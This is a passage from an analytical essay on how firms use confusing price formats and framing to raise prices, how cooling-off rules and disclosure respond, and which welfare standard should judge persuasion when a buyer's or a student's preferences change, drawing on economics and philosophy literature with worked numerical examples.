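*Price Competition under Limited Comparability* (Piccione and Spiegler, 2011) models two firms that sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Suppose a buyer will pay up to £100 for it. Each firm chooses a price and a format for stating it, such as a unit of measurement or a schedule of fees. The buyer starts with one of the firms at random, as if she were already its customer. She switches only if she can compare the two formats and the other firm is cheaper. The format affects whether she can tell which firm charges less, but not how much she wants the product.

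If she could always compare, the firms would undercut each other until the price reached zero. Now suppose there are two formats, and she can compare prices only when both firms use the same one. In equilibrium, each firm picks its format at random with equal odds, so she can compare half the time. Each firm also varies its price between £33.33 and £100. At £100, a firm keeps only its own customers who cannot compare, a quarter of the market, and earns £25 per buyer in the market. At £33.33, it keeps its own half of the market and wins half of its rival's customers, so it still earns £25. Buyers pay £50 on average, and would pay £80 if there were five such formats.

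Competition still has some effect here, because the firms earn only the minimum that buyers' confusion guarantees them. Piccione and Spiegler prove that this happens whenever a firm can choose its formats so that the chance of a comparison is the same whatever format its rival uses, as the coin toss does. (For the converse, they assume that a comparison is equally easy in either direction.)

Firms can earn more than this minimum when some formats are simpler than others. Suppose there are two simple formats and four complex ones. Nobody can compare two different complex formats, but half of buyers can compare any other pair of different formats. Firms then use simple formats for low prices and complex ones for high prices, and buyers pay £62.50 on average.

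If a regulator merges the two simple formats into one standard format, the average price rises to £66.67. An expensive firm would face more comparisons if it used the standard format, so firms use complex formats 67% of the time instead of 50%. The share of buyers who can compare falls from 50% to 44%. A conversion guide that let 60% of buyers, rather than 50%, compare a complex format with a simple one would cut the original average price to £50.50. A single compulsory format would bring the price down to cost. So a standard format works best when every firm has to use it or when buyers can easily compare it with all the others.

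Adding competitors does not necessarily help consumers. In *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion* (Chioveanu and Zhou, 2013), firms rely more on complex formats as their number grows, which may raise total profits and leave consumers worse off. In *A More General Model of Price Complexity*, Chioveanu (2019) finds that firms in large markets almost always choose high complexity. Their profits approach the highest possible level if each increase in complexity confuses buyers less than the last, and the lowest possible level if it confuses them more. Firms have less reason to confuse people when their products really differ. Hefti, Liu and Schmutzler find that firms fully educate consumers whose tastes are polarised.

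Regulators have promoted standard formats partly because few people switch providers. Piccione and Spiegler quote a European Commission report that found only 9% of consumers had changed their current account in two years. The Commission blamed this partly on the difficulty of comparing offers. The figure does not show whether standard formats work, and people may also stay with a bank because they like it or because moving is a nuisance.

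### When rivals' frames cancel out

*Competitive Framing* (Spiegler 2013) extends this approach to frames of any kind. Two firms each choose an offer and a marketing message, and their messages together determine the buyer's frame.

In one example, firms show their prices on bar charts. A chart that starts above zero makes a price difference look larger. If the two firms' charts start at different points, the buyer notices the distortion and imagines a chart that starts at zero. Either firm can therefore cancel the other's framing, and in equilibrium both charts start at zero. Suppose prices can go up to £100, and buyers differ in how large a gap has to look before they respond to it, with thresholds spread evenly from £0 to £60. Both firms then charge £60. If a regulator made both firms start their charts at £25, buyers would respond to smaller price differences and the price would fall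 to £45, so buyers would be better off with the distorted charts that competition eliminates.

The result is different if buyers adopt the first frame they see. Suppose two lenders can each offer either a fixed interest rate or a rate linked to inflation. A borrower who sees the fixed rate first thinks in nominal terms, so the linked loan looks risky to her, while one who sees the linked rate first thinks in real terms and finds the fixed loan risky. If avoiding the apparent risk is worth 2 percentage points to borrowers, the lenders charge between 1 and 3 points above cost, and borrowers pay an average of 1.5 points above cost. When the lenders offer different kinds of loan, the borrower always takes the kind she saw first. If one inflation-linked offer were enough to make every borrower think in real terms, competition would bring the rate down to cost.

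### A sales talk that wears off

Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, study a single seller whose frame temporarily makes a better product seem worth more. Once the effect wears off, the buyer can return her purchase at no cost, and she does so if it is worth less to her than she paid. If all buyers are alike and the seller can offer whatever he likes, he gains nothing from framing. He can charge the product's full value to an unframed buyer without using a frame, and if he used one to charge more, she would return the product.

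Framing becomes profitable when a regulator makes a seller offer a cheap basic package, as American cable companies often must. Suppose each group of channels is worth £10 to a customer, and supplying x groups costs the company £x²/2. The efficient package has 10 groups, and the regulator requires the company to offer 4 groups for £20. The basic package would leave the customer £20 better off, so without framing, the company can charge at most £80 for 10 groups.

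| | Groups sold | Price | Company's profit | Customer's gain when calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No framing | 10 | £80 | £30 | £20 |
| Frame makes a group seem worth £12 | 12 | £116 | £44 | £4 |
| Frame makes a group seem worth £14 | 10 | £100 | £50 | £0 |

The company sells the customer more channels than is efficient and takes most of her gain under the weaker frame, and takes all of her gain under the stronger one. She keeps the package in both cases because it is still worth at least what she paid and she compares it only with having no package. If she compared it with the basic package, she would return it and gain £20. A right of return would therefore protect her better if the company also had to remind her of the basic package when she was calm.

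When buyers differ, strong framing can reduce the seller's profit, because less interested buyers may choose the premium version in the shop and return it later. Weaker framing can raise total welfare if there are few such buyers, since the seller then offers them a better product than he would without framing.

### Changing the frame during the sale

Ostrizek and Shishkin (2022), in *Screening With Frames*, allow the seller to change the frame during the sale. In their main example, a casual buyer values a unit of quality at £4 and a keen buyer at £6 under a high frame, such as a sales pitch. Under a low frame, when buyers are calmer, these values are £3 and £5. Half the buyers are casual and half are keen, but the seller cannot tell them apart. A product of quality q costs q²/2 pounds to make.

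With a single menu, the seller does best by using the high frame and offering a standard product of quality 2 for £8 and a premium one of quality 6 for £32. The premium product would be worth £36 to the keen buyer, but she would choose the standard one if the premium one cost more than £32. The seller makes a profit of £20 from each pair of buyers, one casual and one keen.

He can raise this to £22.50 by selling in three stages. Buyers can leave at any stage.

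1. Under the high frame, he offers the premium product for £36. Anyone who wants something else has to continue.
2. Under the low frame, buyers decide whether to go on.
3. Under the high frame again, he offers a standard product of quality 3 for £9 and a decoy of quality 9 for £45.

The casual buyer goes through all three stages and takes the standard product. The keen buyer would like it too, but she knows that under the high frame at stage 3 she would choose the decoy. At stage 2, the decoy is worth no more to her than its price, so she would leave. At stage 1, she therefore sees that continuing would get her nothing, and she buys the premium product for £36. Nobody takes the decoy, but it prevents her from getting the cheaper product. (She is exactly indifferent at several points, and the model breaks ties in the seller's favour. Slightly different prices would make her preferences strict.)

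The trick requires the buyer to predict her choices correctly, though she cannot commit to them. Ostrizek and Shishkin point out that a seller could not use information this way, because a buyer's beliefs must average back to her prior and her plans remain consistent.

Naive buyers, who expect their current tastes to last, do worse. The decoy acts as bait for them. The keen buyer continues because she wants a product of quality 8 for £40. Once calm, she no longer wants it but continues anyway, expecting to leave at the next stage. When the frame changes back, she buys quality 6 for £36. The casual buyer pays £16 for a product that is worth £12 to him when he is calm.

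The table also shows the effects of two remedies, giving buyers a right to return products when calm and requiring the seller to use the low frame throughout.

| | Casual buyer's product | Keen buyer's product | Profit per pair | Keen buyer's gain when calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One menu, high frame | 2 for £8 | 6 for £32 | £20 | −£2 |
| Three stages, buyers with foresight | 3 for £9 | 6 for £36 | £22.50 | −£6 |
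| Three stages, naive buyers | 4 for £16 | 6 for £36 | £26 | −£6 |
| Changing frames, right to return | 3 for £9 | 5 for £25 | £17 | £0 |
| One menu, low frame | 1 for £3 | 5 for £23 | £13 | £2 |

A right to return stops buyers from paying more than they think a product is worth when calm, but the seller still charges them that full value. Requiring neutral presentation leaves the keen buyer with a gain of £2, because the seller can no longer change the frame to keep her away from the standard product. However, he then makes the standard product much worse so that she won't want it, and the total gain to buyers and seller falls from £17 to £15.

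### Cooling-off periods in theory and practice

In the European Union, buyers have 14 days to return things they bought online or otherwise outside a shop. Ostrizek and Shishkin suggest that legislators think people who choose to enter a shop need less protection. In their model, this is true of buyers with foresight, who stay at home if they expect to overpay. But naive buyers enter the shop expecting to get the bait, so they also need a right to return goods bought there.

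A British rule on guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance provides some field evidence. This insurance covers the difference between what a driver paid for a car and what an ordinary insurer pays if the car is written off. Dealers sold it as an extra, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) worried that buyers focused on the car were taking insurance they did not want or need. Since September 2015, dealers have had to provide more information and then wait two clear days before completing the sale. According to the FCA's *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, as quoted by the trade publication Asset Finance International, sales by dealers were 16% to 23% lower than they would have been without the rule. The FCA had expected a fall of 32.5%. Shopping around more than doubled, but the average price rose slightly, to £387 by August 2017.

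Some buyers decided against the insurance on reflection, as the models predict. But others may have found a cheaper policy elsewhere, and some dealers stopped selling the insurance. The rule also gave buyers new information along with the delay, so the fall in sales doesn't show how much was due to the effect of a frame wearing off. A compulsory pause is probably stronger than a right to cancel, because with a pause, a buyer who does nothing ends up without the insurance.

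Ownership may also make a right of return less effective. A buyer who takes a product home may become attached to it before the effect of the sales talk wears off, much as ordinary collectors were reluctant to swap the object John List had just given them.

The evidence on price presentation is more encouraging. In *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter (2020) ran an experiment with more than 34,000 customers of a cinema's online shop. When the shop hid the surcharge for 3D films, more people selected 3D tickets, but more also dropped out when they saw the full price at the checkout. The two effects cancelled out, leaving overall demand unchanged. This supports showing people the total before they pay, at least for a small and simple purchase. But these customers had learned the price by the time they decided, so the result is weak evidence about a frame that changes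 how much someone wants a product.

### What the models assume

The sellers in these models know which frames are available and what each one does. Ostrizek and Shishkin also assume that a given frame moves all buyers in the same direction and doesn't change which of them values quality most. They note that drawing attention to a car's emissions could break this rule, since it may make some buyers value a "green" car more while putting others off cars altogether. Their results hold under some exceptions, but a seller who misjudged the strength of a frame might set a decoy that attracted the wrong buyer or nobody. The seller must also be able to commit to the whole sequence of offers, or he does no better than with a single menu.

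Piccione and Spiegler treat buyers' ability to compare each pair of price formats as fixed. In practice, buyers might learn to convert between formats or avoid firms whose prices they can't understand, and Piccione and Spiegler suggest this could push firms towards clearer prices.

Remedies that rely on second thoughts also depend on the frame wearing off. Salant and Siegel think it usually does, because theories of memory imply that irrelevant cues fade quickly. They cite studies in which classical music in a shop led people to buy more expensive wine, but these purchases do not show how buyers felt about the wine a week later. Ostrizek and Shishkin's results still hold if part of each frame's effect carries over to the next stage, as long as the new frame has more influence than the old one. However, if a sales talk gave someone a lasting taste for expensive wine, she would not want to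 return the bottle when the cooling-off period ended.

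## Which preferences should measure the receiver's welfare?

If a sales talk gives a buyer a lasting new taste, whether it harmed her depends on which of her tastes we use to judge it. A welfare benchmark is the standard we use to judge whether an outcome is good or bad for the receiver. Economists have proposed several benchmarks for people whose preferences change or vary.

Whether persuasion harms the judge whose threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4 depends on which of her preferences measure her welfare. Under silence, she wrongly acquits 30 defendants in 100. After the speech and the looser test, she wrongly convicts 45 in 100. Her original preferences weigh both errors equally, so by that measure her expected loss rises from 0.30 to 0.45. Under her new preferences, a wrongful conviction counts only two-thirds as much as a wrongful acquittal, so her expected loss after persuasion is 0.45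 × 2/3 = 0.30, the same as under silence.

If the speech had raised her prior instead, the true prior would settle the matter, since court records could show that only 30% of defendants are guilty. No court record can show how bad a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal. (The innocent people she convicts are worse off either way. The question here is only how well the outcome serves the judge's own aims.)

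Her losses under the two standards are also in different units. If we fixed the loss from a wrongful conviction at 1 and raised the loss from a wrongful acquittal to 1.5, her expected loss by the new standard would be 0.45 both under silence and after persuasion. We can compare two outcomes using one utility function, but we can't meaningfully subtract a loss under one function from a loss under another.

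### Earlier tastes and later tastes

One option is to judge both outcomes by the preferences the receiver had before the message. This suits a sales talk that pushes someone into a purchase and then wears off, and it prevents a sender from being judged by approval that his own message created. But it counts against changes that most people would welcome. The girl's autumn week of birdwatching was a waste of a holiday by the tastes she had in spring. This option also requires the receiver to have had preferences before the message.

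Using the receiver's later preferences fixes the birdwatching case, since those are the tastes she will have on the holiday. But it also lets a sender improve his own score by changing her preferences more. Suppose a stronger speech makes the judge value one just conviction as much as seven just acquittals. She then convicts everyone, including 70 innocent people in every 100 defendants, but each wrongful conviction counts only one-seventh as much as a wrongful acquittal. Her loss is 0.10, compared with 0.30 under silence, so the speech appears to benefit her.

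*Advertising and Welfare*, a textbook chapter by Tremblay and Tremblay (2012), recommends judging purely persuasive advertising by the buyer's tastes before the advertisement, and informative advertising by the buyer's tastes after it. Its example of informative advertising is an advertisement about the health benefits of broccoli, which people get from eating it whether or not they know about them. Using the later tastes seems right in this case, but only because the buyer's later beliefs are more accurate. That reason does not apply to someone who wants something new without having learned anything.

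Dixit and Norman (1976), in a paper also called *Advertising and Welfare*, looked for a conclusion that would hold whether welfare is judged by consumers' tastes before or after advertising. They found that the market produces too much taste-changing advertising, even when welfare is judged by the later tastes and includes firms' profits.

For example, suppose a woman would buy 10 − p bottles of scent a year at a price of £p. The only seller, who can make scent at no cost, maximizes his profit by charging £5, and she buys 5 bottles. A campaign costing £8 would raise her demand to 12 − p. He would then charge £6 and sell 6 bottles. His revenue would rise from £25 to £36, so he would gain £3 after paying for the campaign. The table shows her surplus, which is what the scent is worth to her minus what she pays.

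| Standard | Her surplus without the campaign | Her surplus with it | Change for her | Change including his profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tastes | £12.50 | £6.00 | −£6.50 | −£3.50 |
| Later tastes | £22.50 | £18.00 | −£4.50 | −£1.50 |
| Her tastes at the time | £12.50 | £18.00 | +£5.50 | +£8.50 |

Under either fixed standard, society gains only a sixth bottle from the campaign. The bottle is worth £4.50 to her by her earlier tastes and £6.50 by her later ones, and neither covers the campaign's £8 cost. The seller runs the campaign anyway because he also collects an extra £1 on each of the 5 bottles she would have bought without it, which only transfers £5 from her to him. The standards would disagree about whether the campaign is worthwhile only if it cost between £4.50 and £6.50.

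The result depends on the campaign raising the price. Tremblay and Tremblay show that in a model of this kind, firms advertise too little if advertising lowers the price. The result also depends on there being one buyer, or on treating all buyers as one. Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, pointed out that Dixit and Norman had assumed that the people who value the product most by later tastes were already buying it before the campaign. Suppose there is one bottle, which Ann values at £6 and Ben at £4. Ann buys it. A campaign then raises Ben's value to £9, and he buys it instead. Moving the bottle from Ann to Ben is a gain of £3 by later tastes, which Dixit and Norman's analysis leaves out, but a loss of £2 by earlier tastes, so the two standards can again disagree when there are several buyers.

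The last row of the table reflects an objection from Fisher and McGowan (1979), in another comment on *Advertising and Welfare*. According to *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, 1997), Fisher and McGowan argued that Dixit and Norman had overstated their results by ignoring advertising's effect on utility itself. If the campaign makes every bottle more enjoyable, including the first five, the woman may be better off despite the higher price. In their 1979 reply, also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman answered that the real issue was whether people have preferences about advertising itself or whether advertising only shifts their preferences among goods. They suspected that some people would choose the first view because they disliked the consequences of the second.

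Becker and Murphy later took the first view. It avoids the problem of a moving standard because the utility function never changes, but it makes a claim about what people experience that higher demand does not prove. Someone may pay more for scent after a campaign without enjoying it more. Counting the direct effect also does not always favour advertisers. Goddard (1996), discussing *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, reports that Alston and colleagues included this effect in a study of Australian meat advertising. They found a loss to consumers more than ten times as large as the loss under Dixit and Norman's measure. The difference was big enough to turn a net benefit to society into a net loss.

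### What she would choose in every frame

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid choosing between standards by relying only on comparisons where a person's choices agree. Under their rule, x is better for her than y only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. Where her choices conflict, the rule does not rank the options.

This rule never ranks options in a circle. Suppose x beat y, y beat z and z beat x. Then she could not choose anything from a menu of only those three, because each would be beaten by another, yet she has to choose something. Also, nothing she willingly chooses from a menu can be beaten by something else on it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property makes fewer comparisons than theirs.

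The rule works best when frames have little effect on choices. Suppose a woman would pay £9 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number and £28 after seeing a high one. The rule ranks the wine above any sum under £9 and below any sum over £28, which may be all a policymaker needs. If the two prices were only £1 apart, the result would be nearly the same as in standard economics.

But adding a frame can only remove rankings. If another number would get her to pay £40, the rule can no longer rank the wine against £35. The same happens when the judge chooses between acquitting everyone and following the looser test. With a threshold of 0.5 she would acquit everyone, and with a threshold of 0.4 she would be indifferent, so a weaker version of the rule, which allows for ties, ranks acquitting everyone higher. If another speech lowered her threshold to 1/3, a wrongful conviction would count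 half as much as a wrongful acquittal. She would then follow the test, because her expected loss would be 0.225, compared with 0.30 for acquitting everyone. Her choices would now conflict, so the rule could no longer rank the two options. A sender can therefore make the rule less useful by finding another effective speech.

An analyst must also decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else chose for the receiver. The colour of a car would, so it is part of the option. They treat the time at which the receiver decides as part of the frame, because it would be replaced by the time at which the other person decides. They accept that other analysts may classify features differently.

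To get more rankings, Bernheim and Rangel would set aside choices that people made without properly taking in the facts. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors don't want to be hit by a car, so we should ignore that choice and look at how they cross when they are paying attention. But the judge heard the speech and the evidence properly, so we have no such reason to ignore either of her thresholds. We could ask her which threshold she would rather use, but she would have to answer in some frame too. Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking which frame she should answer in leads to another question of the same kind, with no natural place to stop.

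### A theory of her mistakes

An analyst who knows how a frame distorts choices may be able to infer the underlying preferences. In 2012 Rubinstein and Salant proposed starting with a theory of the distortion and finding the preferences that could have produced the observed choices.

This can recover much more than looking for agreement can. The employee described earlier values pension plans X, Y and Z at 1, 2 and 3, and adds 1.5 to whichever plan is the default.

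| Default plan | Her order of preference |
|---|---|
| X | Z, X, Y |
| Y | Y, Z, X |
| Z | Z, Y, X |

Only her preference for Z over X is the same in every row. But if an analyst can see the defaults and knows that being the default only makes a plan more attractive, he can compare each pair of plans when neither is the default. She prefers Z to Y when X is the default, and Y to X when Z is the default. Her underlying order is therefore Z, Y, X.

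The answer is only as reliable as the theory. If the 1.5 is the value to her of not filling in forms, keeping the default is not a mistake, and an employer who moved her to Z against her wishes would be ignoring a real loss to her.

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020) estimate what everyone prefers from the people whose choices do not vary with the frame. In the disease problem, 72% of students chose the sure programme in the "saved" version and 22% in the "die" version. If the two groups were alike and "saved" never made anyone less likely to choose the sure programme, 22% would choose it in both versions, 28% would choose the gamble in both, and the other 50% would switch. Of the 50% who would not switch, 44% (22 out of 50) prefer the sure programme.

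If the students who switch have similar underlying preferences to those who don't, 44% is also the best estimate for everyone. But people may switch because they care less or find the choice harder, and such people may also prefer different things. Without an assumption about them, the share of all students who prefer the sure programme could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. Goldin and Reck developed ways to study how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to frames, and illustrated them with data on automatic enrolment in pension plans. For the judge, their approach would mean looking at what similar judges choose when the speech does not sway them, and assuming that she shares their underlying preferences.

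People can also make the same mistaken choice every time. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, describe someone deciding whether to drink. Alcohol adds 1 to his payoff, but being drunk lowers it by 2. He takes his state of mind as given, so he reasons that a drink would add 1 whether he is drunk or sober. He drinks, gets drunk and ends up at −1, when he could have stayed at 0. Since he would always choose the drink, Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks drinking above not drinking. Dalton and Ghosal's model ranks it below, because it includes the effect of drinking on his state of mind, which he ignores.

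*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives an example of how little choices can reveal about well-being. A man always shares a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty if he kept it all. He might be happiest if someone else gave him the whole prize, because he would then have the money without the guilt. We could not find this out by letting him choose between dividing the prize himself and having someone else give it all to him, because he would feel guilty about choosing the second.

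### Informed or "laundered" preferences

Many economists and philosophers would measure someone's welfare by what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Such preferences are sometimes called "laundered" because her errors have been washed out of them. The economist John Harsanyi defended a version in which a person's true preferences are those she would have with full information, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind.

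This standard works best when the sender has exploited a false belief. A household that overlooks sharp rises in interest rates would refuse the adviser's floating-rate loan if it understood the risk, so his recommendation harms the household even if it is content with the loan. The man choosing between two flats would reject the closer one if he considered the street noise along with the journey and the rent. In both cases, we can correct the error without deciding what the receiver ought to value.

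We cannot do this for the judge. She already knows that each kind of error is possible, and more facts about the defendants would not tell her how to weigh one error against the other. If both speeches are fair reminders of something important, she may settle on 0.4 after hearing the prosecutor last and on 0.5 after hearing the defence last. Even unlimited calm reflection might lead her to different conclusions depending on where she started. Informing her can also change her weights, as Conlon found when he told buyers things they already knew.

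In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the whole approach, which they call preference purification. They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the faults should reveal consistent preferences. They see no good psychological reason to expect this. A cafeteria customer, for example, might take the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when it is not. He may know everything about both and reason perfectly, and still find cake more tempting when it is right in front of him. He has made no errors, so correcting errors would not change his choices.

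Bernheim makes a related point about people who choose by following simple procedures. If someone has no underlying objectives, a standard based on finding her true preferences has nothing to measure. This criticism is less damaging where we can name the error and show that correcting it changes the choice, as with the household. It is strongest for effects like anchoring, where the only evidence that the person has made a mistake is that her preferences are inconsistent.

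### Judging her opportunities

Sugden's own proposal, from 2004, is to look at what a person can choose instead of which preferences an outcome satisfies. By this opportunity standard, she is at least as well off if she can still get everything she could before, whether or not her wants are consistent over time. He sees her as a responsible agent who treats her past, present and future choices as her own. He also showed that competitive markets can do well by this standard even when people's preferences are inconsistent.

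The standard is useful for someone whose tastes keep changing, because nobody has to predict which options she will want next year. It also gives a clear reason to object when sellers remove options or make them hard to find. But it gives no reason to object to a speech that changes what she wants while leaving her options alone. The wine merchant's third bottle adds to his customers' opportunities, so it would not be harmful by this standard even if it steered them all to a worse deal. The standard also cannot rank two situations if each offers something the other lacks.

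### All the benchmarks applied to the judge

The comparison with silence shows whether the judge would be better off if the prosecutor could not communicate at all. A court that is thinking of banning only the speech should instead compare the outcome with what would happen if the prosecutor used his original test. With that test the judge convicts only 30 innocent people, so her loss is 0.30 by her earlier tastes. By her later tastes the loss would be only 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.20, which is less than the 0.30 she loses with the speech and the looser test.

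So the speech leaves the judge worse off by her new standard too, for much the same reason as in Dixit and Norman's analysis. The scent seller raises his price because the woman is willing to pay more, and the prosecutor gives the judge worse evidence because she is more willing to convict. If the prosecutor gave the speech but kept the original test, the judge's verdicts would not change.

The original test and the looser one convict the same guilty people, but the original convicts 15 fewer innocent people, so anyone who minds convicting the innocent at all would prefer it. Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* describes a similar case in trade. A seller spends some of his goods on changing a buyer's tastes, gets better terms from her, and leaves her with less of both goods than she would have had otherwise. She is then worse off by her earlier tastes, her later tastes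 or any other standard that values both goods.

To apply the opportunity standard, we can compare the ways the judge could reach verdicts under each test. With the original test, she could reproduce the looser test's results by convicting a random 15 of the 40 people the original clears. She could not reproduce the original's results from the looser test, so the looser test gives her fewer opportunities. But it gives her more than silence does, because she can always ignore it.

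| Benchmark | Speech and looser test, compared with silence | Speech and looser test, compared with the original test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tastes | Worse (0.45 against 0.30) | Worse (0.45 against 0.30) |
| Later tastes | Equal (0.30 against 0.30) | Worse (0.30 against 0.20) |
| Agreement between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 | Worse, if the rule allows for ties | Worse |
| Agreement when a threshold of 1/3 is added | No ranking | Worse |
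| Theory of mistakes: the speech distorted her values | Worse | Worse |
| Theory of mistakes: the speech corrected a neglect of the guilty | Equal | Worse |
| Informed preferences | No ranking unless reflection settles her threshold | Worse |
| Opportunity | Better | Worse |

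## What standard is left when the person's values are still forming?

The judge had a threshold before she heard the prosecutor, so we can compare her new one with it. People who are still working out how to live may have no earlier standard to use. Suppose a student who has never thought much about religion starts going to Friday dinners with a strict religious community. If she joins, she will probably come to care about prayer and obedience, on which she now has no view. Her earlier tastes are no guide to whether joining would be good for her, and the community will have partly shaped her later ones.

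### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that the student could settle the matter by thinking harder. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, as seeing colour for the first time does. Some also change what a person cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both. Her examples are having a first child and, in a thought experiment, accepting an offer to become a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, including a friend who once had doubts, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want.

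People usually make big decisions by imagining each possible future and choosing the one that seems best. Paul argues that this fails when the choice depends on what a transformative experience would be like. The student doesn't know what living in the community would be like for her, or what she would want once she was there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several objections. Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. It seems reasonable to look. Paul replies that someone who relies on other people's reports is not basing her choice on what the experience would be like, and that she should judge its value for herself in such a personal decision.

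The objectors are probably right that the student could learn something about the community by staying there for a week. But the box is a poor comparison, because looking into it does not change what people count as enjoyment, whereas joining the community may change what the student counts as a good life.

### Weighing present and future selves

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) proposes treating a person as a group of selves who exist at different times. The present self decides for all of them, using a weighted average of their utilities. He illustrates this with two versions of a man deciding whether to adopt a child.

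| | Value of child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If the man stays child-free, his values don't change, so that life scores 12 in the first version and 120 in the second. If his present self gets three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38 in the first version and (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99 in the second, so he should adopt only in the first. In the second version, he would prefer being a parent both before and after adopting, but adopting would make him value his life far less.

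In these examples, only extreme weights would change the answer. In the student's case, less extreme weights may change it. Suppose she values life outside the community at 10 and life inside it at 6, but would value life inside at 14 if she joined. If her present self gets three-quarters of the weight, joining scores 8 and she should stay out. If her present self gets only a quarter, joining scores 12 and she should join.

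Pettigrew thinks she must give every self some weight, unless she finds its values morally abhorrent. She may owe more weight to a self whom the decision will affect most, and she can give less to one she does not recognise as herself. These rules allow both answers. She may also not have set any weights yet, or not have formed the values they would apply to.

Averaging still lets a recruiter improve his own score. If the community made her so devoted that she valued life inside it at 30, joining would score 12 even with three-quarters of the weight on her present self. The calculation also assumes we can measure both selves' values on one scale. Pettigrew has a method for this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats its success as an open question.

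### What a list of later preferences leaves out

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn argues that a person can know all her possible later preferences and still lack what she needs to choose well. Economists usually represent such a choice as a decision tree that shows her beliefs and utilities at each point. Spohn describes pairs of situations that he thinks have the same tree but call for different choices.

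Suppose a traveller faces two choices with the same decision tree. In the first, he has fallen for a €3,000 holiday in a brochure, and he can commit himself to booking it or sleep on it and perhaps change his mind. In the second, he is about to walk down a street of souvenir sellers whose goods he doesn't want, and he can ignore them or listen and perhaps change his mind. The utilities and the chances of a change are the same in both, but many people would sleep on the holiday and ignore the sellers. The tree does not show whether he considers his later point of view better or worse than his present one.

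Spohn's other pair of examples involves beliefs. A patient can take a test that may tell him whether he has a disease, and a traveller who doesn't write down two possible train times may forget one of them. Both may become certain, but only the patient has reason to welcome it. With Spohn's payoffs, the test raises the patient's expected utility from 0 to 1, while forgetting lowers the traveller's from 0 to −1, assuming that which time he forgets is unrelated to when the train leaves. We could therefore repair this tree by adding the probability that each later belief is true. The same repair works for the holiday example only if tastes can be right or wrong.

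Spohn thinks each person can judge for herself which points of view are better. This standard helps someone who knows she makes bad decisions when tired or excited. It helps the student less, because her idea of a better point of view is still forming too. The community may teach her that doubt is a kind of pride, and then every step towards certainty will look like an improvement to her.

### Working towards a value one does not yet grasp

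Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks how people can give themselves new values. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, it is not really new, but if it does not, she seems to have acquired it by accident or from other people. She also cannot create a value by approving of it, because her approval would have to rest on values she already has.

Callard's answer is aspiration, in which a person has a faint sense of some value and works to understand it better. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she gives the example of someone who listens to classical music partly to get a good grade. The listener is embarrassed that the grade matters to her and is trying to become someone who listens for the music's sake. On this view, the later self sets the standard, and the earlier self's efforts succeed if they bring her closer to it.

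This suggests checking whether the student comes to depend less on her teachers. Callard compares an aspirant to a child learning to ride a bike, who needs less and less support from her helper. If after a year the student can explain what prayer does for her and disagree with her teachers about it, she is probably learning to value something, but probably not if she still needs them to tell her what to feel.

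However, Callard tells Marshall that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiring is a way of learning about value and nobody can learn what is false. If the community's values are worthless, the student is not aspiring, however hard she works. An observer would therefore need to know whether those values were worth having before using the theory to approve of her change.

### Approval that the message itself produced

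A simpler approach is to ask the student later whether she is glad she joined. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a careful version of this test for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. A nudge passes if the people it affects would afterwards judge themselves better off. Pettigrew takes this to mean the judgement they would make if they had all the relevant evidence and reasoned without error.

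But if a message changes someone's values, she will use the new values to judge it. Any message that also makes her approve of it will therefore pass the test, which is called the self-endorsement problem. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test can be indeterminate for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. The student might be equally glad to have joined or to have stayed out.

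Asking the person both before and after does not solve this. The student has no settled view beforehand, and the unhappy parent would both times approve of a choice that left him worse off.

Perhaps her approval should count only if she knows how the change came about. Suppose the community's recruiters looked for homesick students and rehearsed their friendliness. If she found out after two years and felt cheated, that would be strong evidence against them. But she might thank them, like a man in an example from Pettigrew (2021), *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get him to adopt, and when he learns of this, he loves his child so much that he is glad they did it. Telling the student about the methods before she joins would be a better safeguard, because she could then decide whether to join using values the community had not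 yet shaped.

The student could also ask which values she would like to have, which is a question about her higher-order preferences (preferences about her own preferences). Pettigrew objects that these often change along with the preferences they are about, so she may want to be devout only once she is. They are more useful when they stay the same. If she has always wanted to be someone who keeps her friends, and still does, she has a reason to object to a community that makes her drop them. But always deferring to earlier higher-order preferences could rule out any deep change. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and tells his wife to regard him as gone if he loses his ideals. Under that rule, a student with equally firm views about religion could never convert legitimately, whatever she learned.

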